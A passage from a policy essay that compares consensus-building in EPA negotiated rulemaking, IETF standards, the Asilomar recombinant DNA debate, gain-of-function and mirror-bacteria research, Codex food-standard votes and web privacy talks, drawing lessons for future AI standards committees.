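These results contradicted what officials had been telling Congress. A government review had reported that negotiation was faster, citing a study that found an average saving of eleven months. That study included only four negotiated rules. The review also cited an EPA official's estimate that negotiation had saved six to eighteen months on seven rules. It also said that negotiation had cut the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Coglianese traced the 80 per cent figure to speeches by a former head of the EPA and found no analysis behind it. The true share for 1987 to 1991 was about 26 per cent.

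Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes litigation. If every negotiated rule had a 35 per cent chance of a lawsuit, six or more of the twelve would still end up in court about one time in five. The data do count against the official claim, because if the true chance were 20 per cent, six or more lawsuits would happen only about one time in fifty.

### How to count a negotiation

In a reply published the same year, Harter called the findings "meaningless" and objected to how Coglianese had measured time. Some agencies had published a proposal long before they considered negotiating, and counting from that date would make the talks look slow. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced that it intended to negotiate. This favoured negotiation, because it left out about four months of preparation that the figure for ordinary rules included.

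Harter had a stronger point about a rule on leaks from chemical equipment. The committee had finished its work by the summer of 1990, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and the EPA included the agreed text in a much larger rule that it issued in 1994. Coglianese replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

The choice makes a big difference with so few cases. Counting the equipment rule's time only up to the committee's last meeting lowers the average for the twelve from 1,013 days to about 898. Another rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years after one party left the talks and the committee failed to reach full consensus. Leaving it out as well lowers the average to about 750 days, nearly a year less than for EPA rules in general, though the different starting points explain about four months of that gap. Excluding the pesticide rule is reasonable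 for estimating how long successful talks take, but not for deciding whether to start talks, because an agency does not know in advance which ones will fail.

Harter and Coglianese also disagreed about lawsuits. Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued "intact". Coglianese found that outsiders had. For example, chemical trade associations with no seat on the committee sued over a list of substances in a rule on furniture coatings. Participants sued as well. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued over the rule. Harter later argued that Coglianese had ignored differences between lawsuits. Judges did decide only two of the six cases, but most challenges to ordinary EPA rules also end without a ruling.

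Agencies chose which rules to negotiate based on their chances of success, so the negotiated rules should, if anything, have done better than average. Under official guidance, agencies were to look for a small number of affected parties with some common ground, and for issues on which "no party will have to compromise a fundamental value". The EPA did not negotiate its national air quality standards or its main rules on hazardous waste.

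Coglianese thinks negotiation creates disputes of its own. People argue about who gets a seat, and later about what the agreement meant. An agreement on cleaner petrol didn't mention a second phase of limits. The American Petroleum Institute claimed that this ruled them out, while the EPA thought it was still free to impose them. People also get angrier about a broken promise than an ignored comment, particularly if they gave something up to get the promise. Oil companies and a trucking association sued even though one report had called the petrol agreement nearly litigation-proof, and Venezuela and Brazil won a case against the rule at the WTO.

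### Satisfied participants

Negotiation had purposes besides saving time and avoiding lawsuits. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reported a study in which Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein questioned participants in negotiated and ordinary EPA rulemaking. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought the rules were better. This was true of business, environmental and government participants. Two-thirds of the negotiators believed they had substantially affected the outcome.

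Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and consider it more important than saving time. They define legitimacy as the acceptability of a rule to the people who helped develop it. This is much narrower than Scharpf's idea of legitimacy, which also concerns people who did not take part.

The study found little sign that the negotiators were satisfied because they had captured the agency. The EPA seemed equally responsive to outside groups under both methods, and participants in both named the EPA itself and big business as the most influential parties. People rated the process higher if the rule benefited their organisation, but negotiators were still more satisfied after the researchers allowed for that. Negotiators may also have rated the process highly to justify the effort they had put in. Freeman and Langbein consider this largely irrelevant, since a rule that people accept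 for a psychological reason is still one they accept, and 95 per cent of participants named something they disliked.

That answer works if the aim is a rule that participants accept, but it is less convincing if the aim is a good rule. The Regulatory Review's *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success* points out that a policy can satisfy every participant because it reflects the lowest common denominator, or because the group has talked itself into believing in it. The survey also can't show whether goodwill lasts, and some of the groups that sued over negotiated rules had sat on the committees.

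### Who can afford a seat

Kerwin and Langbein found that 35 per cent of the negotiators they questioned thought at least one affected interest was not represented in the negotiations, and 12 per cent had needed to press the EPA to include them. These figures come only from people who were included, so they probably understate how often interests were excluded.

Taking part also requires a lot of time and money. In figures Coglianese collected, negotiators used about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemaking, and industry groups spent an average of nearly $700,000 on each negotiation. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, spent 30 full days on a rule about wood stoves and thought that written comments would have taken three. Freeman and Langbein found that smaller and poorer groups had more trouble deciding whether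 to join and felt short of resources after joining. These disadvantages did not seem to give richer groups undue influence over the results, but the researchers inferred this largely from participants' perceptions.

Anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF, but most of the standards it publishes have an author from a company. Of the 773 standards in Simcoe's main comparison, 88 per cent had at least one author with a company address and 17 per cent had one from a university. University authors were more common on nonbinding documents, at 23 per cent. These figures do not give each group's success rate because they cover only published documents, and authors let more than a third of all proposals expire.

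Having an author from a university or non-profit was also associated with a delay of about five months for standards, relative to other documents. The delay shrank to about three months and became statistically uncertain when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. He suggests that such authors have little to trade. A large company can license a patent cheaply or give way on one standard to gain support for another, whereas an academic typically works on only one or two. Simcoe also cites a 2008 study of wireless standards by Aija Leiponen, which found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals. Connections may help, or well-connected companies may have better technology.

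### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI committees is that people fight harder over documents with consequences. A European harmonised standard should take longer to agree than a report describing test methods, because the standard has legal weight. The IETF's second type of document also suggests a way to handle an unresolved dispute. The IETF once published a proposal for managing network congestion as experimental, engineers tried it, and the ideas later returned as a candidate standard. An AI committee could likewise publish an experimental test for whether a model resists shutdown. However, opponents could use this option to push every clause about catastrophic risk into documents that nobody has to follow.

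Most of these disputes were about money, including who should bear the costs. Oil companies and environmental groups did not have to settle whether smog existed before bargaining over cleaner petrol. A company that wants its own protocol to win can accept a licence fee or more time to redesign its products. Such offers are worth much less to someone who thinks a clause is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, and someone who thinks the catastrophe is imaginary sees no reason to make them. An AI committee will face disputes over both money and the danger itself, because companies that doubt the danger would often have to pay for the safeguards.

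Both sets of data also leave out subjects that never reached a committee. A steering group must approve each new IETF working group, and agencies screen rules before they negotiate. If the members of an AI committee keep loss of control out of its scope at the first meeting, a study of delays would record nothing, or even a quick success. Abandoned work is more visible. Agencies gave up on 13 of the 67 negotiations they had announced by the end of 1996, before any consensus could develop. The share would probably be higher in a body where some members prefer no rule.

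Harter thought negotiation would not work for a regulation that affected so many industries, in such different ways, that a few people could not represent them. The 1990 law recommends no more than 25 committee members for the same reason. General-purpose AI affects nearly every industry, and the dispute about catastrophe involves fundamental values, so an agency applying these criteria would probably not have chosen to negotiate a rule on it.

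## Genetic engineering and pathogen research

Three times in the past fifty years, biologists have had to decide what to do about a hazard that nobody had observed. In the 1970s they worried that splicing genes might create a new epidemic, in the 2010s that altered flu viruses might escape from a laboratory, and in 2024 that somebody might build bacteria that no immune system could stop. These disputes were less about money, and more about whether the danger existed, than most disputes over internet standards and environmental rules. The first ended in an agreement that most participants came to accept, while the second is still going on.

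### A pause by the people who would pay for it

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven American scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxin genes or new combinations of antibiotic resistance. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

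Several of the eleven, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the technique and were postponing work they could have done themselves, so it was hard to accuse them of holding back rivals. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

### Who came to Asilomar

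The letter also called for an international meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where AI researchers later drew up the Asilomar principles in 2017. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led the work on the letter, chaired the meeting and settled the guest list. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such research, relevant experts, and others whom the session chairs wanted. They did not seek official representatives of organisations. A few lawyers spoke, and the journalists promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

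Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. It asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Attendees never formally discussed the letter at the meeting. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the organiser Sydney Brenner recalling that most people read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended, and one member, Jonathan King, said that a single left-wing guest among 150 would have been "a set-up".

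The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore told the opening session that gene splicing was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting was not designed to deal with that use. One working group still wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left this out because, Baltimore explained, participants disagreed about whether such limits raised a question about the right to free inquiry. Berg proposed a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

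Leaving out the two hardest subjects, public control and deliberate misuse, made agreement much easier. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but later led to "reactive distrust". Some distrust followed quickly in city councils and in Congress, though the public might have been just as suspicious if nobody had tried to reach an agreement.

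### How a divided meeting agreed

The participants disagreed a good deal. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the second day, when a working group presented long and restrictive proposals. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared the proposals would end up "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, another organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. The virologist Andrew Lewis, who was more cautious, attached a one-man minority report to his group's text on animal viruses, asking researchers to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. The next day his group issued an amended text, signed by eight members, that endorsed biological as well as physical barriers.

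Brenner's main contribution to the meeting was the idea of biological barriers. Researchers could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would be less dangerous. This gave the worried participants a real safeguard and the impatient ones a way to restart their work.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), sorted experiments into four levels of containment according to their estimated risk. The lowest level required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and specially weakened organisms. The statement deferred a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

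The statement acknowledged that participants' "assessments of the risks" might differ. They could sign it anyway, because a scale of this kind requires rough agreement only on which experiments are more dangerous. Someone who thought an epidemic very unlikely could still accept that monkey DNA deserved more care than frog DNA. The statement also called for standards that were strict at first and then tightened or loosened as knowledge improved. Both sides could expect new evidence to prove them right, either by showing that the rules could be loosened or by showing that they were justified.

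Failure would also have hurt the doubters, because the pause would have continued or somebody else would have written the rules. On the third evening the lawyers talked about liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might get the final say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The doubters were in the same position as those in the nine-member example above, who compromise because they fear something stricter.

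The organisers wrote a draft overnight and took it to the meeting on the last morning. Berg wanted to avoid a series of ballots, but Brenner got a show of hands on whether work should resume with safeguards, and more votes followed. Shortly before lunch, Berg asked who supported the whole statement. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Lederberg and two signatories of the original letter that had led to the agreement, Watson and Cohen. The organisers redrafted the text after everyone had gone home. The participants had agreed to this, but it gave the organisers a lot of discretion.

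### Citizens in Cambridge

The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. By December 1975 it had drafted full guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, by then the NIH's director, insisted on a public hearing before issuing them, which many scientists resented. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreement was weakening and dissidents in various communities were threatening to get the research regulated locally or banned. He issued the guidelines on 23 June. They bound only NIH-funded researchers, though other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

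On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new laboratory. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments in the two highest containment classes, later extended by three more months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides, and that experiments in the lower classes, which some scientists thought just as dangerous, could continue.

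The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on it. In his report (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find any without "preconceived views". He appointed residents, among them a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

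The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council voted unanimously to turn nearly all of this into law, with support even from the mayor who had led the campaign against Harvard. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who took opposite sides on the research, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson.

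This is good evidence that laypeople can handle a dispute that divides experts. But the board had an easier question than the scientists did, because the NIH had already written detailed rules. The residents could ask whether the rules were strict enough for their city without working out how likely an epidemic was.

### Why the rules loosened

Within six months the NIH guidelines needed revision. Fredrickson blames the molecular biologists who drafted them for not consulting enough experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the strain in most laboratories, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH had expected the rules to evolve but had not included a procedure for changing them, partly to avoid the cumbersome formal methods of regulatory agencies. The rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

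Meanwhile, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and largely dismissed the fear about K-12. The virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus was. Opponents had sued to stop this experiment, but a court ruled for the government in March 1978.

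Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, lowered containment requirements for others and set out how to make further changes. The government also added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later decisions. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the strain. Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. That June it declined to add a ban on weapons work, on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it.

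Congress considered a dozen bills on the research and passed none. Fredrickson points out that it would be unfair to judge the people at Asilomar by the fact that no epidemic came, since they could not have known this. Watson judged both them and himself that way. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* says that he came to regret his early support for the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation.

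### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. More than half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations in nature would warn of a pandemic, but critics thought the experiments had risked causing one.

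The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first asked the journals to withhold the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it reversed itself and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

Scientists resumed the argument in 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had assessed the risks and benefits. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories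 could do it safely.

Both sides tried to calculate the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who favoured a halt, used the record of American high-containment laboratories to estimate about a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infection would start a pandemic, and got roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. Assuming a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year a laboratory did this work. Fouchier answered that his own laboratory had vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs, quarantine plans and much better equipment than average. After allowing for these, he expected a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

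The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's figure implies an expected toll of about 0.04 deaths a year. Each side chose a defensible starting point, as the sceptics and the concerned group did in the forecasting studies. Fouchier was right that an average of all laboratories may not describe the best one. But his result depends on several safeguards failing independently, and they could fail together in a careless or badly run laboratory.

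In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked its biosecurity advisory board for recommendations. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages for the board. The firm found too little data on human error to estimate absolute risks, so it mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of ordinary ones. The board's May 2016 report did not choose between the competing estimates. It found that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight: work likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended reviewing each such project before funding it, and said some studies should not go ahead at all.

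This compromise seemed workable on paper, but people then disputed the definition. The government adopted a similar review in December 2017 and lifted the funding pause. Only a handful of projects went through the review over the next few years. Supporters could take this as proof that dangerous work was rare, and critics as proof that funders were not referring such work for review. The covid-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that it had started in a laboratory, made the question far more political. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they did, and ended it for such work in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and officials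 missed the September deadline for a new policy.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror-image cell.

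In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the risks of creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack it. It would struggle to digest most food, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a way to remove it. The group concluded that researchers should not create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they were safe, and that funders should make clear they would not support such work. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

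One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Like the 1974 signatories, she accepted the limit herself before asking others to accept it. Her reversal was also informative because she had a professional interest in finding the work safe, whereas a biosecurity specialist may object as a routine part of the job.

At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants broadly accepted that nobody should build a mirror organism, which is not yet possible. They disagreed about how early research toward one should stop. The hardest case was a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins. It would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a living mirror cell. Some chemists objected that the threat was remote and that broad restrictions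 would block useful medicines. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

### What made agreement easier

In 1974 and 2024, some of the scientists who asked for restraint stood to lose by it. But in the dispute over enhanced viruses, the loudest critics mostly studied epidemics or security and would have lost little from a halt. The virologists had built careers and laboratories around the work, so they had reason to think they were being asked for a sacrifice the critics would not have to make. Mirror life was also easy to give up in 2024, because few people were working on it and no company was selling it.

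The fear about recombinant DNA was unusually easy to test. Researchers could start with a weakened strain, feed it to mice and stop if something went wrong. No ethical experiment can show whether an altered flu virus would spread among people, and much of the research that might reduce the uncertainty is itself in dispute. Scientists can study how immune cells react to mirror-image molecules, but a full test of the danger from mirror bacteria would require making the bacteria.

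The NIH adapted its genetic engineering rules as results arrived, moving experiments from one containment level to another, nearly always to a lower one. The rules on enhanced viruses have changed about as often, but mostly because of accidents, a pandemic and a change of president, so neither side has had much reason to see a new version as an answer to its argument. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria doubted that any containment would be good enough, since a single escape could be permanent. Adjustable containment levels would be of little use for the bacteria themselves, although they could still govern the chemistry that leads up to making them.

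An AI committee's dispute would share features with all three cases. Developers can test a model in a closed system and add safeguards before they release it, much as the NIH's researchers did. But once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies. A pause would be expensive for the companies that had to observe it, as it was for the virologists but not for the few people who hoped to build a mirror cell.

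## Food standards, web privacy and autonomous weapons

Asilomar ended with a text that almost everyone there could accept. In some disputes, food regulators, web engineers and diplomats could not produce such a text. The food regulators voted. Participants walked out of two negotiations about online and biometric privacy. The diplomats kept talking for 13 years about weapons that select their own targets.

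### Hormones in beef

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of the UN's food and health agencies. Its member governments try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a simple majority can decide. The standards are voluntary, and until 1995 a country that disliked one could ignore it with little consequence.

A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect in January of that year. Under the agreement, a country that follows Codex standards is presumed to comply with trade law, while a country with stricter rules may have to defend them with a scientific risk assessment. A WTO representative told one Codex Alimentarius Commission session that governments could have to justify any stricter measure if another country challenged it. A Codex vote could now help decide a trade dispute.

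The European Community had banned growth hormones in farm animals since 1988. The ban also covered imported meat, and American ranchers used the hormones widely. Codex takes scientific advice from the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent specialists. In the late 1980s, the committee had found that residues of these hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice. The Europeans answered that long-term effects, including cancer, remained uncertain and that consumers did not want the meat. They also argued that regulators should ask whether anyone needs a new production technology, a test that Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* calls the "fourth criterion", after safety, efficacy and quality. The Europeans won the first vote on hormones among Codex members in 1991.

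According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of its 1995 session, Spain, speaking for the EU, asked to postpone the decision on limits for five hormones until after a European scientific conference later that year. The members refused by 31 votes to 28 in a roll call. The United States then requested a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the commission's promise to be more transparent, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland dissociated themselves from the warning, and Britain from the whole statement.

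The same meeting then took up bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Spain again proposed a delay and this time won 33 to 31. The two similar disputes ended in opposite ways because a few countries changed sides. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed the first delay but supported this one, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya switched the other way. Twenty years later, DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reported that the hormone was still on the agenda, even though the expert committee had assessed it for a third time.

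### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. The expert committee set a safe daily intake and proposed residue limits. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the same data and disagreed. The only study in people had involved six healthy young men, which the authority thought too few to set an intake that would protect more sensitive consumers. As *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) explains, the EU told Codex in 2010 that such data could not establish a safe intake and therefore could not support residue limits.

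China submitted its own residue studies. The expert committee reviewed them and kept its proposals, but noted that people who eat a lot of lung might need a separate limit for that tissue. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), the unofficial US embassy there, stressed that this did not affect the limits for other tissues.

After the members failed to agree in 2010, the chair set up an informal group of 11 members and two observers, one from the animal-drug industry and one from a consumer federation. University of Reading (2011) reproduces the chair's account of the group's meetings, which did not produce a consensus. USTR, the US trade office, accused opponents of letting politics interfere with a scientific decision.

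In July 2012 Ghana called for a vote. The EU asked for a secret ballot, although its observer had denounced the use of one in 1995. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed to a secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the ractopamine limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. The standard allows 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

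If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. Both the ractopamine standard and the hormone standard would have failed under ISO's two-thirds rule. The ractopamine standard would probably also have failed a population test like CEN's, because the EU counted China, India, Russia, Turkey, Iran and Egypt among its allies, and together with the EU these countries had about half the world's people.

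The American delegation considered the scientific questions settled, except those about lung tissue, and attributed the opposition mainly to consumer concerns. That was unfair to the European Food Safety Authority, which had objected to the data. But the EU prohibits drugs used only to promote growth, so a better study would probably not have changed its vote. Trade interests mattered among supporters of the limits. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the United States, Brazil and Canada, which could now challenge import bans more easily.

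### Did the losing countries comply?

Three months after the 1995 Codex vote on hormones in beef, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind members (Hansard, 1995). Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1997 a WTO panel ruled against the ban, using the Codex standards as its benchmark. Earthjustice, whose environmental lawyers opposed the ruling, explains in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that the panel told Europe to either adopt the standards or produce scientific evidence of an identifiable risk.

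The WTO's Appellate Body softened this in 1998. It held that a country may choose more protection than Codex offers, but that precaution does not excuse the country from assessing the risk. It also found that the EU had not assessed the risk adequately. The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed tariffs on European goods from 1999. The American tariffs were worth about $117 million a year. A deal in 2009 eased the dispute by letting more hormone-free American beef into Europe.

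The EU and eight other countries entered formal reservations on the ractopamine standard. 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* argues that a standard must be universally accepted to apply universally, and reports that China, Russia, India and others would also keep their positions. Russia began barring American meat over the drug in early 2013. In 2019 two of the largest US meatpackers, JBS and Tyson, announced that they would stop taking pigs raised on it because they wanted to sell pork to China. Although China had been on the losing side, its market influenced American farms more than the standard influenced Chinese law.

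The vote did make a difference in Taiwan, which is not a Codex member. Its legislature had been divided over American beef, but it allowed ractopamine residues within weeks of the vote. A narrow majority can probably persuade a wavering government, especially one that needs an international standard to justify its decision politically.

The US delegation, which had been on the winning side, wrote that adopting standards by vote should be a rare exception. Members nevertheless voted again in 2023 to adopt standards for zilpaterol, a related drug, over the opposition of the EU, China, Norway and Thailand (Leprêtre, 2024). In 2012 the EU had tried to keep zilpaterol from reaching the expert committee, arguing that the assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus anyway. The United States replied that nobody should prejudge a substance before scientists had studied it, and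 the members sided with the United States.

### Abstaining without blocking

Codex has a rule for countries that don't want to apply a standard but are willing to let others adopt it. In 1995 the members adopted four statements on the role of science in their decisions. The last covers cases where members agree on how much protection public health needs but differ about other considerations. A member may then abstain from accepting the standard "without necessarily preventing the decision by Codex". At the time, a government accepted a standard by formally notifying Codex, so a country could decline a standard that others adopted.

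The EU wanted to delete this statement. A working group failed to agree on the wording, and the members adopted the original text over European opposition. Trade law probably explains the objection. Once a standard existed, an exporter could cite it at the WTO whether or not the importing country had accepted it. A country that abstained therefore gave up its best chance to stop the standard and got little in return.

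The rule also covers less than it appears to, because it applies only when members already agree on the necessary level of protection. They did not agree that anyone could calculate a safe dose of ractopamine. The rule would help even less in a dispute about losing control of AI. A country can stop treated beef at its border, but a country that rejected a weak AI standard would still face the danger from systems that others built under it.

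### Do Not Track

In 2011 browser makers began to add a setting called Do Not Track. Users could turn it on to ask websites and their advertisers not to follow them around the web, and the browser then sent a short signal with every request for a page. Microsoft and Apple added the signal in the spring of 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to LWN, a news site about free software. The signal was easy to build, but it was hard to decide what a website should do in response, since nothing obliged a website to do anything.

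The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a working group in September 2011 with privacy advocates, browser makers and advertising companies. One document would define the Do Not Track signal, and another would set out what a site had to do if it promised to honour the signal. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), the group had largely finished the first document by 2013. The second was much harder, because members could not agree whether a site that received the signal could still count its visitors or measure how well an advert worked. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) lists five editors for the second document. Four of them, two from Google and two from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, had left by the end of 2014.

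Taking part also burdened smaller organisations. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, started W3C's Do-Not-Track Community Group so that consumer and privacy groups could contribute without following every call, mailing list and meeting.

Microsoft made agreement harder in 2012 by turning the signal on by default in a new version of its browser. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express a user's choice. In July 2013 the chairs rejected the industry's proposed text. Later that month Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped to develop Do Not Track, resigned because he saw no path to consensus. In September the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the American industry's self-regulation programme, also left. It complained that after two years the group still had not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent.

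The remaining members turned both documents into candidate standards in 2015 and 2016, but very few websites obeyed the signal. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes the closure to too little deployment and no sign that it would increase.

Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the "normal technology" essay, took part in the group. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, quotes his explanation that agreement was possible only if the advertising industry had some reason to consider failure worse. It had none, because tracking would continue if the group failed. The doubters in the nine-member example are in the same position when the default is no rule.

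A later signal, Global Privacy Control, supports his diagnosis. It works much like Do Not Track, but California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, partly because it had ignored the signal.

### The facial recognition walkout

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, convened talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. Nine privacy groups quit the talks in June 2015 (Lever, 2015, *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech*). They had asked the companies to agree that, at a minimum, a person should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. Biometric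 Update's *Privacy advocates pull out of U.S. facial recognition discussions* quotes their complaint that industry would not accept even this.

Both sides appealed to fairness. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their business (Grant, 2015). Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the trade associations had taken a weaker position than the companies they represented, most of which already asked for customers' permission. Without consumer groups, he added, people could only call it an "industry" process. The NTIA answered that the talks had made good progress, partly thanks to the privacy groups, and that it would continue with whoever wanted to attend. Government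 Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015) reported that technology groups would write the code alone.

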